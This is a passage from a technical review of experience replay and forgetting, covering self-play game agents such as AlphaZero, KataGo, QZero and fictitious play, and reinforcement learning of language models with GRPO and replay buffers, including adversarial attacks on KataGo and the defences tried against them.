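V(sᵢ) is the value that search gave the chosen move in each position, and z is the game's result. Suppose the player lost, so z = −1, and the last three values were 0.6, 0.2 and −0.8. The squared errors are 2.56, 1.44 and 0.04, and their average, about 1.35, is the regret of the first of these three positions. Averaging to the end of the game gives higher regret to mistakes that went unnoticed for a long time.

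Positions that appeared only in the search have no result of their own, so the agent has to predict their regret. Most positions have almost no regret, which makes its exact value hard to learn. Tsai and colleagues therefore train one part of the network to rank positions by regret and another to estimate the regret itself. The ranking is used to select one position from each game. That position enters a small buffer, which holds up to 100 positions in the main experiments, if there is space or if its regret is higher than the lowest in the buffer.

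Half of all games start from this buffer. The probability of choosing position i is

P(i) = R(i)^(1/τ) / Σⱼ R(j)^(1/τ)

With τ = 0.1, the exponent is 10, which is a very strong preference. A position with a regret of 0.8 is about 18 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.6. After each game from a stored position, the agent updates its regret:

R_new = (1 − α) · R_old + α · R_latest

Tsai and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each update moves a position's stored regret halfway towards the regret from the latest game. If a position has a stored regret of 0.8 and the agent then plays it with a regret of 0.2, the stored value falls to 0.5. A second game with a regret of 0.2 lowers it to 0.35. Because one good game could be luck, the averaging keeps the agent from dropping the position too soon. Even so, the first update makes the position about 110 times less likely to be drawn than another that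 stayed at 0.8.

The method ended training ahead of both alternatives in all three games. The table gives its lead in Elo points:

| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |
| Average | 77 | 89 |

A lead of 77 points corresponds to winning about 61% of games. Tsai and colleagues also continued training a strong 9×9 Go network for another 40 rounds. Its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2% with the new method, but stayed at about 70% with AlphaZero's training and 69% with Go-Exploit's. Strong players rarely make mistakes, so deliberately choosing those mistakes for training should help them most.

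These controlled comparisons gave each method the same number of training positions, but Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment only twice. Their method also took about 25% longer per round with the small networks in the main test, but only about 3% longer with the larger Go network.

Go-Exploit's rank is less certain. It finished below AlphaZero in Go and Hex by these Elo ratings, but it did better than AlphaZero against an established outside program in all three games, so differences of this size evidently depend on the opponent.

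Tsai and colleagues also checked whether the agent corrected its mistakes. In Go, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the buffer to 0.296 when they left. The drop was smaller in Othello, from 0.828 to 0.638, and in Hex, from 0.848 to 0.657. Part of each drop would have happened without any learning, because the buffer selects positions after unusually bad predictions, so their regret would tend to be lower in the next game anyway, and it discards the positions with the lowest regret. The gains in playing strength are better evidence that the extra practice worked.

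Braun's chess program uses both kinds of selection. About half of its games start from archived positions when any are available, and the rest start after up to eight random opening moves. An archived position qualifies only if it is undecided and has two or three plausible moves, and the new game takes a branch that the program hasn't played yet. The program draws 30% of the archived starts uniformly and otherwise favors positions where search strongly corrected the network's value estimate. Braun didn't measure how much this added to the program's strength.

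### Generating practice for one hard problem

An agent that needs to solve only one problem can train entirely on that problem and others like it. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes such a run for KataGo on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a famously difficult Go problem. Self-play games began from positions in the problem, but KataGo received no information about which moves human experts thought were best. The run adjusted each game's starting score so that KataGo evaluated the position as even, which made every point matter. It also cut the training window roughly in half so that positions from the problem would fill it sooner.

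AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in 2025, goes further by generating new problems. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When a problem is too hard, a language model produces many variants, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof then trains on these by reinforcement learning while still working on the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the competition's hardest, after days of computation.

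A variant doesn't need to come with a solution because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Self-play has the same advantage, since the rules determine who won. Training on variants may produce a very narrow skill, but that matters little if the program trains a separate copy for each problem and can return to the original network afterwards.

### Learning Go from replay without search

All the programs so far use search to produce better moves for the network to imitate. QZero, from Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, learns Go on the full 19×19 board without any search. It is closer to DQN than to AlphaZero. One network estimates a value Q for each possible move, and self-play fills a FIFO replay buffer with transitions. The training target is

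y = r − γ · Σ π(a′|s′) · (Q(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′|s′))

The minus sign follows the reward because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The policy π gives higher probabilities to moves with higher values, and α controls how strongly it favors them. The log term rewards varied play.

QZero's targets depend on its own estimates, which are meaningless at the start. In three attempts to train it from scratch on these targets, the network collapsed and gave the same output for every input. Liu and Wang then used the actual results of games as targets at the start of training, and all three attempts succeeded. QZero uses actual results only in this opening stage, whereas AlphaGo Zero used them throughout training.

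Training took five months on seven graphics cards. One card played the games and the other six trained the network, whereas AlphaZero used most of its hardware for self-play. Liu and Wang cut the buffer from 300 million transitions to 150 million to reduce staleness, but they didn't run the two sizes side by side. They also adjusted other settings often in the first two months, so the buffer size is another design choice whose effect wasn't measured separately.

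Liu and Wang measured QZero's strength by having it play people on an online Go platform. It always chose the move with the highest value, without search, and its rank settled at 5 dan on a scale that goes up to 9. They estimate that this corresponds to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. The original AlphaGo's network was rated about 2,200 without search, and they call the two comparable. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different groups of opponents, and it doesn't extend to the full AlphaGo program that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 without search, about 1,000 points more than QZero.

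During training, Liu and Wang tracked progress by having the latest network play earlier versions. They averaged its last ten results against each version and added up the averages. The total rose in almost a straight line, which they take as a sign of steady improvement. The platform rank is stronger evidence, because the total, as described, would rise even if the network had stopped improving. Each new version in the pool would add about half a point.

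QZero shows that an agent can reach a good amateur level at Go by replaying its own games, without search during training. There was no matching run with search, so Liu and Wang leave open which approach makes better use of the same hardware.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares AlphaZero with an agent that looks only one move ahead and stores the resulting value targets in a replay buffer. Both agents were trained on two smaller games, Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, with the same number of training positions and updates. Perfect solvers supplied the true values.

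The simpler agent predicted values more accurately than AlphaZero in both games, and none of its 20 training runs per game diverged. It also played matches against an AlphaZero agent that used 512 simulations per move, scored from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game). It averaged −0.09 in Connect Four, using at most 7 network evaluations per move, and 0.38 in Hex, using at most 49. Boige and colleagues suggest that training may be stable because the players alternate, so an overestimate for one side becomes an underestimate for the other instead of growing, but they have not tested this.

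In Othello and 9×9 Go, the simpler agent lost to MiniZero, an AlphaZero program that searched with 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better in both games when Boige and colleagues gave it the simpler agent's value estimates and kept its own policy and search. Replay without search had produced better value estimates, but turning them into strong moves still required search.

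## Did self-play systems avoid forgetting?

AlphaGo Zero's developers, Silver and colleagues, reported that it learned smoothly throughout its three-day run, without the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting that earlier papers had led them to expect. Other teams later ran harder tests of the same method and found that some skills came and went during training, and that strong programs had weaknesses that self-play had not corrected.

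### What AlphaGo Zero's rating curve measured

The evidence was a curve of Elo ratings that climbed during training. Silver and colleagues computed the ratings from games between versions of the program from different points in the run. They also ran games against older programs with known ratings. If the program had suddenly become much weaker overall, the curve would have dropped.

A narrower loss could go unnoticed, because forgetting how to answer an opening that opponents no longer play doesn't affect a version's rating.

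AlphaGo Zero abandoned lines of play during training. After 10 hours it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours its most common corner sequence was one that professionals also play, and it later switched to a new variation. The rating curve can't show whether the program could still respond well to the sequences it had dropped.

The curve also doesn't show what kept training stable. The program had a replay window of 500,000 games, but it also used search, random move choice and a checkpoint test. Silver and colleagues report no run without the window, so their result doesn't show whether replay was necessary.

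### ELF OpenGo and Nash averaging

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Facebook team rebuilt AlphaZero and published the code. The team copied AlphaGo Zero's window of 500,000 games, which typically held games from more than 25 versions of the network. The main run used about 20 million games and 1.5 million batches. An earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and the final program was stronger.

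Tian and colleagues tracked progress with two kinds of rating. Self-play Elo compares each version only with the one before it and adds up the differences. This rating rises as long as each version beats its predecessor, even if it would lose to an older one. Nash averaging instead requires every version to play every other version:

1. Convert each win rate p into a score, log(p / (1 − p)). It is zero for an even match and positive for the stronger side.
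2. Find a mix of versions that no single version beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two people each choose a version to play for them.
3. Rate each version by its average score against that mix.

Suppose version B beats A in 75% of games, C beats B in 75%, and A beats C in 60%. Self-play Elo puts C about 380 points above A, although A usually wins when they meet. For Nash averaging, a win rate of 75% gives a score of 1.10 and one of 60% gives 0.41. The equilibrium mix is 42% A, 16% B and 42% C. A's rating is then

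0.16 × (−1.10) + 0.42 × 0.41 ≈ 0

B and C also come out at zero, so Nash averaging rates the three versions as equals.

By this measure, ELF OpenGo lost skill between 300,000 and 400,000 batches, but its self-play Elo didn't show the loss. A program with AlphaGo Zero's replay window can therefore get worse while a rating based on consecutive versions shows no decline.

AlphaGo Zero's curve did not necessarily hide a similar drop. Silver and colleagues also tested their program against outside players, and they used a checkpoint test, which ELF OpenGo lacked.

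Tian and colleagues compared training with and without the test, using small networks and the same hardware for 12 hours. The network trained without the test won all 100 games. They attribute this to speed, because dropping the test and the waiting it required let their system produce more than five times as many training games. Any protection the test gave against forgetting mattered much less than the extra training games, at least in a short run.

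### Strength that fluctuated

The team also tested the main program against three opponents: one at advanced amateur level, one at typical professional level, and the superhuman prototype. Its win rates trended upward but fluctuated considerably, even against the weaker two. The opponents were fixed, so they can't have caused the fluctuations.

Reducing the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, did not steady the results. At an even lower rate, training became unstable and brought little improvement. Tian and colleagues suspect that the self-play games had become too similar because nearly identical networks were playing them. They suggest that low learning rates may require a larger window.

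The clearest sign of forgetting comes from ladders in Go, where one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. The outcome often depends on stones far from where the chase starts. Human beginners learn ladders after a few examples, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions from games on an online server and tested the program on all eight orientations of each position throughout training. It generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse each time the rate was reduced, and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 simulations per move instead of 1,600. The researchers suspect that the network memorized particular ladders and never learned a general rule.

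This is better evidence of forgetting than a falling rating, because the test positions stayed the same and the program got worse at them. The cause is less clear. The team stopped and restarted the training system each time they lowered the learning rate, so either the restart or the lower rate could have caused the decline.

### Early resignations

A self-play program can also lose variety in its training data. Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overestimated White's chances, so it resigned too soon when it played Black. This made the games in the window less varied. Training on these games could make the network even more confident in White, which would lead to more early resignations.

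The warning sign was an unusually low error in predicting results. If White wins nearly every stored game, a network can predict the winner without evaluating the position.

The fix was to sample Black wins and White wins equally often. If White had won 90% of the games in the window, each Black win would be sampled nine times as often as each White win. The prediction error then returned to a normal level and stayed there. The system also waited for a minimum number of games before training, because otherwise the network quickly overfitted to the first few.

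### Cycling

Even with varied games, an agent can keep cycling through the same strategies. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by finding the best response to its latest version. It starts with rock, switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so self-play Elo would rise forever even though the agent never improves.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, breaks this pattern by answering the average of all past play. After one rock and three papers, for example, the best answer is scissors, which would beat three of those four moves and lose to one. The table shows how the shares develop if the agent starts with rock and repeats its last move whenever two answers are equally good:

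| Moves so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 109 | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| 1,054 | 31% | 33% | 36% |

The shares approach one third each, which is the Nash equilibrium. An opponent can't gain an advantage by knowing that the agent plays each move a third of the time. But the latest version of the agent still plays a single predictable move. Only the average across versions is hard to beat, so the agent needs some way to store it.

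Real games can contain cycles like this too. KataGo's public training site rates each network in games against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". According to the site, the ratings may still be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other.

### Learning an average strategy

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, combined fictitious play with neural networks. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each agent trains two networks from two buffers:

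- **Best response.** A Q-learning network looks for the best answer to the other players' current behavior. It trains on recent transitions from a FIFO buffer, since old ones show opponents who have since changed.
- **Average strategy.** Another network learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. These come from a reservoir buffer, which gives early and late choices the same chance of being kept.

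The agent usually plays the average strategy and sometimes the best response, so the other players learn to answer its average behavior.

The rock-paper-scissors example shows why the average strategy needs a reservoir. In the run above, the last 78 of the 1,054 moves are scissors. A FIFO buffer of 70 moves would contain nothing else, and a network trained on it would play only scissors. A reservoir of the same size would hold about 22 rocks, 23 papers and 25 scissors.

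In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, the method approached a Nash equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. In limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized game, it played almost as well as superhuman programs that relied on extensive expert knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero's window keeps old games rather than old opponents, so it is not a form of fictitious play. AlphaGo's opponent pool came closer to fictitious play.

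DeepMind went further with AlphaStar, which reached the top rank in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. It trained in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier agents. The main agents played each other and these copies, and more often faced opponents they struggled to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which could include weaknesses that no past version had attacked.

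The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) also plays against a league, a buffer of its own past versions, and some deliberately flawed players. It cycles through different strategies during training, and its past versions expose it to styles of play that the handmade opponents lack.

An agent can earn a high rating against such opponents and still have serious weaknesses. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a Pokémon agent trained with fictitious play won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But when the researchers trained an exploiter against each of their four top-rated agents, every exploiter won about 100% of its games after three million training steps.

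### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, also trained an opponent, called an adversary, in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and played early versions of KataGo first, then later versions and versions that searched more deeply.

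The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule added.

The new adversary found a much deeper problem. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

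This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of games against the original program using 4,096 simulations per move, a level well above the best human players. Even when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attack won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo but plays badly and loses to human amateurs. Amateurs lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, so the results form a cycle. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had expected such cycles to become less common as players get stronger.

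People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which is an enormous advantage.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of game records, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move.

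*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained to break each defence:

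| Defended network | Adversary | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

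Every defence failed against at least one new attack, though search often helped. *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the same experiments, reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 simulations. The defences also increased the computing needed to find an attack. Still, the new adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds used less than 5% as much computing as the network it defeated.

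*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines both designs. This network evaluated circular groups better than an ordinary network did, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that it was still vulnerable.

With at least 16 simulations per move, each new version of KataGo in the nine-round experiment usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one. The researchers attribute this retention of earlier defences to a training window large enough to hold games from every previous round.

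That is a plausible case of replay preventing forgetting, but the experiment didn't include a smaller window for comparison. The adversaries also kept beating earlier versions of KataGo after their own windows no longer held any games from before the previous round, so their skill evidently carried over without replay. Some of KataGo's skill may have carried over the same way, since all nine adversaries used variations of the same attack.

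KataGo has grown stronger since these tests, with new networks in March and April 2026. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match in July 2026. But Shin had a two-stone head start in the deciding game and won it with calm, solid play, so his victory is weak evidence about the cyclic weakness.

A month later, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately foolish, chaotic way (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark resembles what Wang and colleagues found, but it is not a test of the newest networks.

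### Forgotten or never learned?

A program can only forget a skill it once had. ELF OpenGo's performance on ladders qualifies because it fell from a level the program had already reached. The evidence mostly suggests that KataGo never learned the right response to the cyclic attack.

One reason is that the necessary positions rarely occur. A group of stones survives by having enough liberties, the empty points next to it, or by enclosing empty points called eyes. In an *Ars Technica* article about Go, KataGo's developer, lightvector, suggests that the network learns to count these points by moving along a group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the network counts the same points repeatedly, and the group looks much safer than it is.

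This faulty method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the developer adds that self-play produces too few cyclic groups for the network to learn them well. These groups can vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, its eyes and the surrounding groups. Learning to handle one variation doesn't reliably help with the others, which would explain why new versions of the attack keep working.

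Other programs have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should never beat a superhuman program. Human players have also beaten both programs with the attack. A gap in the games that self-play produces is a simpler explanation than several programs each learning the skill and then forgetting it.

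One result could be evidence of forgetting. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on the latest KataGo network also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. KataGo may have evaluated cyclic groups correctly early in training and later forgotten how. The early network could equally have played so differently that the adversary couldn't get it to form a ring. Testing networks from different stages of training on the same cyclic positions would help settle the question.

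KataGo also seems never to have learned to handle the "gift" attack, which exploits the superko rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The developer found that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes, even though the network receives the rule as an input. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games, so ignoring the rule rarely hurts KataGo's play.

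More replay of ordinary self-play games would do little about either weakness, because few of those games contain the relevant positions. A pool of earlier versions would help only if one of them could attack a ring. KataGo's developers had to add such positions from outside self-play, and some came from people who had found new versions of the attack while playing online.

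## Does replay help language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Replay can help a language model keep what it learns during reinforcement learning and can reduce the compute needed for training, but most training still doesn't use it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the field as overwhelmingly on-policy, meaning that the model writes new answers, trains on them for a few updates, and never trains on them again.

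A model training on mathematics may stop solving problems it solved earlier in the same run. It may also lose general abilities it had before the run, such as following instructions. These two kinds of loss need separate tests, and most of the evidence on replay concerns the first kind.

### Learning from a group of answers

Some answers are easy for a computer to check. The solution to a math problem is right or wrong, and a program passes its tests or fails them. A common way to train on such answers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. Each step has five parts:

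1. **Sample.** Draw a batch of problems, and have the model write a group of answers to each, often 8 or 16.
2. **Score.** Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. **Compare.** Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. **Update.** Make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.
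5. **Discard.** Throw the answers away and start again with the updated model.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25. The original GRPO also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For each token, or piece of text, the update tries to increase

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

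where A is the answer's advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ within the limits shown. With ε at 0.2, a token in a correct answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, so a single batch can't move the model very far.

A group of answers provides no training signal if all of them are right or all are wrong, because every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get every answer wrong in 66% of groups. If its success rate drops to 0.1%, this happens in more than 99% of groups, and the model has very little chance of relearning the solution.

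The useful training data therefore changes during a run, even when the problems are drawn at random from a fixed set. Problems become useful once the model sometimes solves them and stop being useful once it always does. The model's answers also change as it trains. These changes cause what Shen and colleagues call endogenous forgetting.

### Measuring what a run loses

An average score can rise while the model forgets, because gains on some problems outweigh losses on others. Shen and colleagues therefore follow each test problem separately. They estimate its pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, at regular points in training, and compute two measures:

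- **Attained gain** is the best pass@1 so far minus the pass@1 at the start.
- **Unrecovered loss** is the best pass@1 so far minus the current pass@1.

Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time at first, 80% halfway through, and 50% at the end. The attained gain is 60 points and the unrecovered loss is 30, so the net improvement is 60 − 30 = 30 points. The same subtraction works for averages over all the problems.

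Both measures can come out too high, because the best of many noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance. To check for this, Shen and colleagues used half of the sampled answers to pick the best point in training and the other half to measure the score there. Although this method tends to understate forgetting, they still found substantial forgetting in mathematics, even on problems from the training set, but little on the training problems in coding.

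They also report pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct, which shows how many problems the model can solve at all. If the success rate on a problem drops from 5% to 0.1%, pass@1 falls by only 4.9 points, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 6%.

### The same answers in a different order

Shen and colleagues tested whether the changing data causes forgetting by training two new copies of the starting model on answers with positive advantages from GRPO runs. They used ordinary supervised learning, with one pass through the data. One copy saw the answers in the order they were produced, and the other saw them in random order.

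The tasks were competition mathematics, programming, and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. The table gives results in percent or percentage points, first for the original order and then for the shuffled order.

| Task and model | Unrecovered loss | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 7.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
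| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 / 3.6 | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 7.3 / 4.4 | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 / 2.9 | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 12.4 / 4.3 | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 / 2.8 | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 |

Shuffling reduced forgetting in all six cases. The copy trained in the original order reached higher peaks on individual problems every time, but it lost more of what it had gained and finished with a lower pass@1 in four cases. Since both copies trained on the same answers, the order must account for the difference.

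For Llama on coding, Shen and colleagues also compared how well the two copies fitted old and new answers. Both fitted the current batch about equally well, but the copy trained in the original order fitted earlier answers less well, and its error on them rose gradually during training.

Easy problems drop out of GRPO's useful data once the model always solves them, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the forgetting. When Shen and colleagues put the answers from all-correct groups back into the data, the original order still caused more forgetting in all six cases.

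A live training run can't shuffle its data this way, because it would need answers that the model hasn't written yet, but it can mix in old ones. When Shen and colleagues added replay to the copy that trained in the original order, unrecovered loss fell by 0.8 to 6.9 points and pass@64 rose in all six cases. Pass@1 fell in three of them, by up to 2.6 points.

### Replaying past successes

Shen and colleagues then added replay to GRPO itself. The buffer stores correct answers from earlier in the run, and each step increases

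J = J_GRPO + λ · average of (1/|o|) · Σ log π(token)

J_GRPO is the usual objective on new answers. The sum runs over the tokens of a stored answer o, |o| is the number of tokens, and λ is 0.1. The added term makes the model more likely to write the stored answer again. Like the cloning losses in CLEAR, it copies old behavior, but only behavior that succeeded. The term doesn't use the ratio of new to old probabilities, so an old answer can't receive an enormous weight.

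Easy problems produce most of the successes, so uniform sampling would spend most of the replay on things the model already does well. The method instead chooses a problem q with probability proportional to

(1 − p(q)) · c(q)

and then picks one of its stored answers at random. Here p(q) is the share of correct answers in the latest group for that problem. A problem with one correct answer out of eight has a priority of 0.875, seven times that of a problem with seven correct. The factor c(q) drops to zero when the problem is replayed and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the training set. Without it, a problem with an outdated low score could come up again and again.

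The next table compares GRPO with and without replay after the same number of updates. The last column gives the model's pass@64 before reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | Unrecovered loss | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@64 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 / 2.4 | 93.4 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 76.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 / 1.7 | 31.8 / 58.6 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 22.4 |
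| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 / 3.4 | 23.1 / 25.5 | 54.0 / 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 7.7 / 1.7 | 19.7 / 19.9 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 17.5 / 4.5 | 34.4 / 41.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.9 / 4.1 | 63.0 / 65.2 | 70.3 / 83.7 | 84.8 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 / 3.2 | 66.7 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 9.1 / 6.6 | 60.5 / 59.6 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 80.8 |

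Qwen3-8B shows the pattern most clearly. Without replay, its attained gain in mathematics was 28.2 points, but it later lost 17.5 of them. With replay, it gained only 22.1 points but lost 4.5, so it finished 6.9 points higher than it did without replay. Replay lowered the attained gain in all six mathematics and coding cases, so its benefit came from keeping more of that gain.

Replay did little for pass@1 in three cases. Llama improved by only 0.2 points in mathematics and got 0.9 points worse in coding, and Qwen2.5-3B was almost unchanged in coding. Replay had a larger and more consistent effect on pass@64. In mathematics and coding, it prevented most of the decline in pass@64, but every model still finished with a lower score than it had before reinforcement learning, so replay didn't increase the range of problems the models could solve.

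Replay trains the model on a batch of stored answers as well as the new ones at each step, so it uses more computing for the same number of updates. Some of the improvement could come from this extra training. The shuffling experiment is better evidence about forgetting because both copies received the same amount of training.

### When the model stops finding answers

Cryptarithm puzzles are additions in which letters replace the digits. At first, Qwen2.5-3B solved them 0.4% of the time, though it found at least one correct answer in 64 attempts for 22.4% of the test puzzles. Without replay, it largely stopped improving within 150 steps. It had forgotten how to solve some puzzles. Soon no training puzzle had both right and wrong answers in its group of attempts, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from.

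The final scores fit this explanation. Without replay, pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model must have solved practically every puzzle either always or never. With replay, it recovered puzzles it had forgotten, kept getting mixed groups, and reached 58.6%.

Unrecovered loss barely reflects what went wrong here. It was only 0.2 points without replay and rose to 1.7 with it. When the model forgets a puzzle it used to solve once in a hundred attempts, this adds at most one point to that puzzle's loss and almost nothing to the average. But that rare success may be the only way to start learning the puzzle. In tasks like this one, pass@64 and the share of mixed groups are better warning signs.

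Rare early successes may also explain why replay sped up learning on knights and knaves, where the model began with a pass@1 of 6.5%. The run with replay reached the final pass@1 of the run without it about 3,300 updates sooner.

### Staying close to the original model

Another way to limit forgetting is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is

β · Σ π(o|q) · log(π(o|q) / π_ref(o|q))

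where π_ref is normally the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength. This is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence. RECALL uses the same formula to copy a policy that has finished learning a task, whereas here the reference has learned nothing from the run.

A KL penalty that keeps a model close to its original version protects new skills poorly. If the original model solved a problem 20% of the time and training raised this to 80%, falling back to 20% could reduce the penalty. In mathematics, Shen and colleagues tested two strengths of the penalty. Both limited what the model learned and still left more unrecovered loss than replay. In coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of the original pass@64, which was already high, but sharply reduced the attained gain.

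Replay also allowed larger updates. In mathematics, GRPO collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the KL penalty didn't consistently prevent this. Runs with replay stayed stable at both rates and kept improving.

A third approach has GRPO subtract the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for the same problem, instead of the current group's average. If the model used to solve the problem but now gets every answer in a group wrong, those answers fall below the average. The update then discourages them, but it doesn't show the model which answer used to work. On coding, this approach raised pass@1 above plain GRPO's, but the model forgot more than it did with replay and had a lower pass@64.

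Shen and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They expect the same process to occur in larger models but suggest greater capacity may make the forgetting less severe.

### Starting over with answers from an earlier run

A buffer can also carry correct answers from one training run to the next. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 400 steps. They then had the trained model write 64 answers to each question and stored the correct ones. When they restarted training from the original model, they added two stored answers to every 16 new ones.

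Stored answers can make an otherwise useless group informative. If all 16 new answers are wrong, the two stored successes raise the average reward to 0.11. Dividing each reward's difference from that average by the standard deviation gives each stored answer an advantage of 2.83 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.35.

The new run matched the first run's best score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) by step 135, while the first run needed 380 steps. The new run's best score was slightly higher, at 39.9% compared with 38.2%. On the 2025 exam, the best score rose from 19.8% to 22.3%, and on another contest, AMC 2023, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.2%. The faster start saves computing only if the earlier run already exists, since the first run's 400 steps plus 135 is more than 380. Adding failed answers to the buffer brought no measurable benefit, which Zhang,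 Fu and their colleagues attribute to the wide variety of possible mistakes.

### How much computing can replay save?

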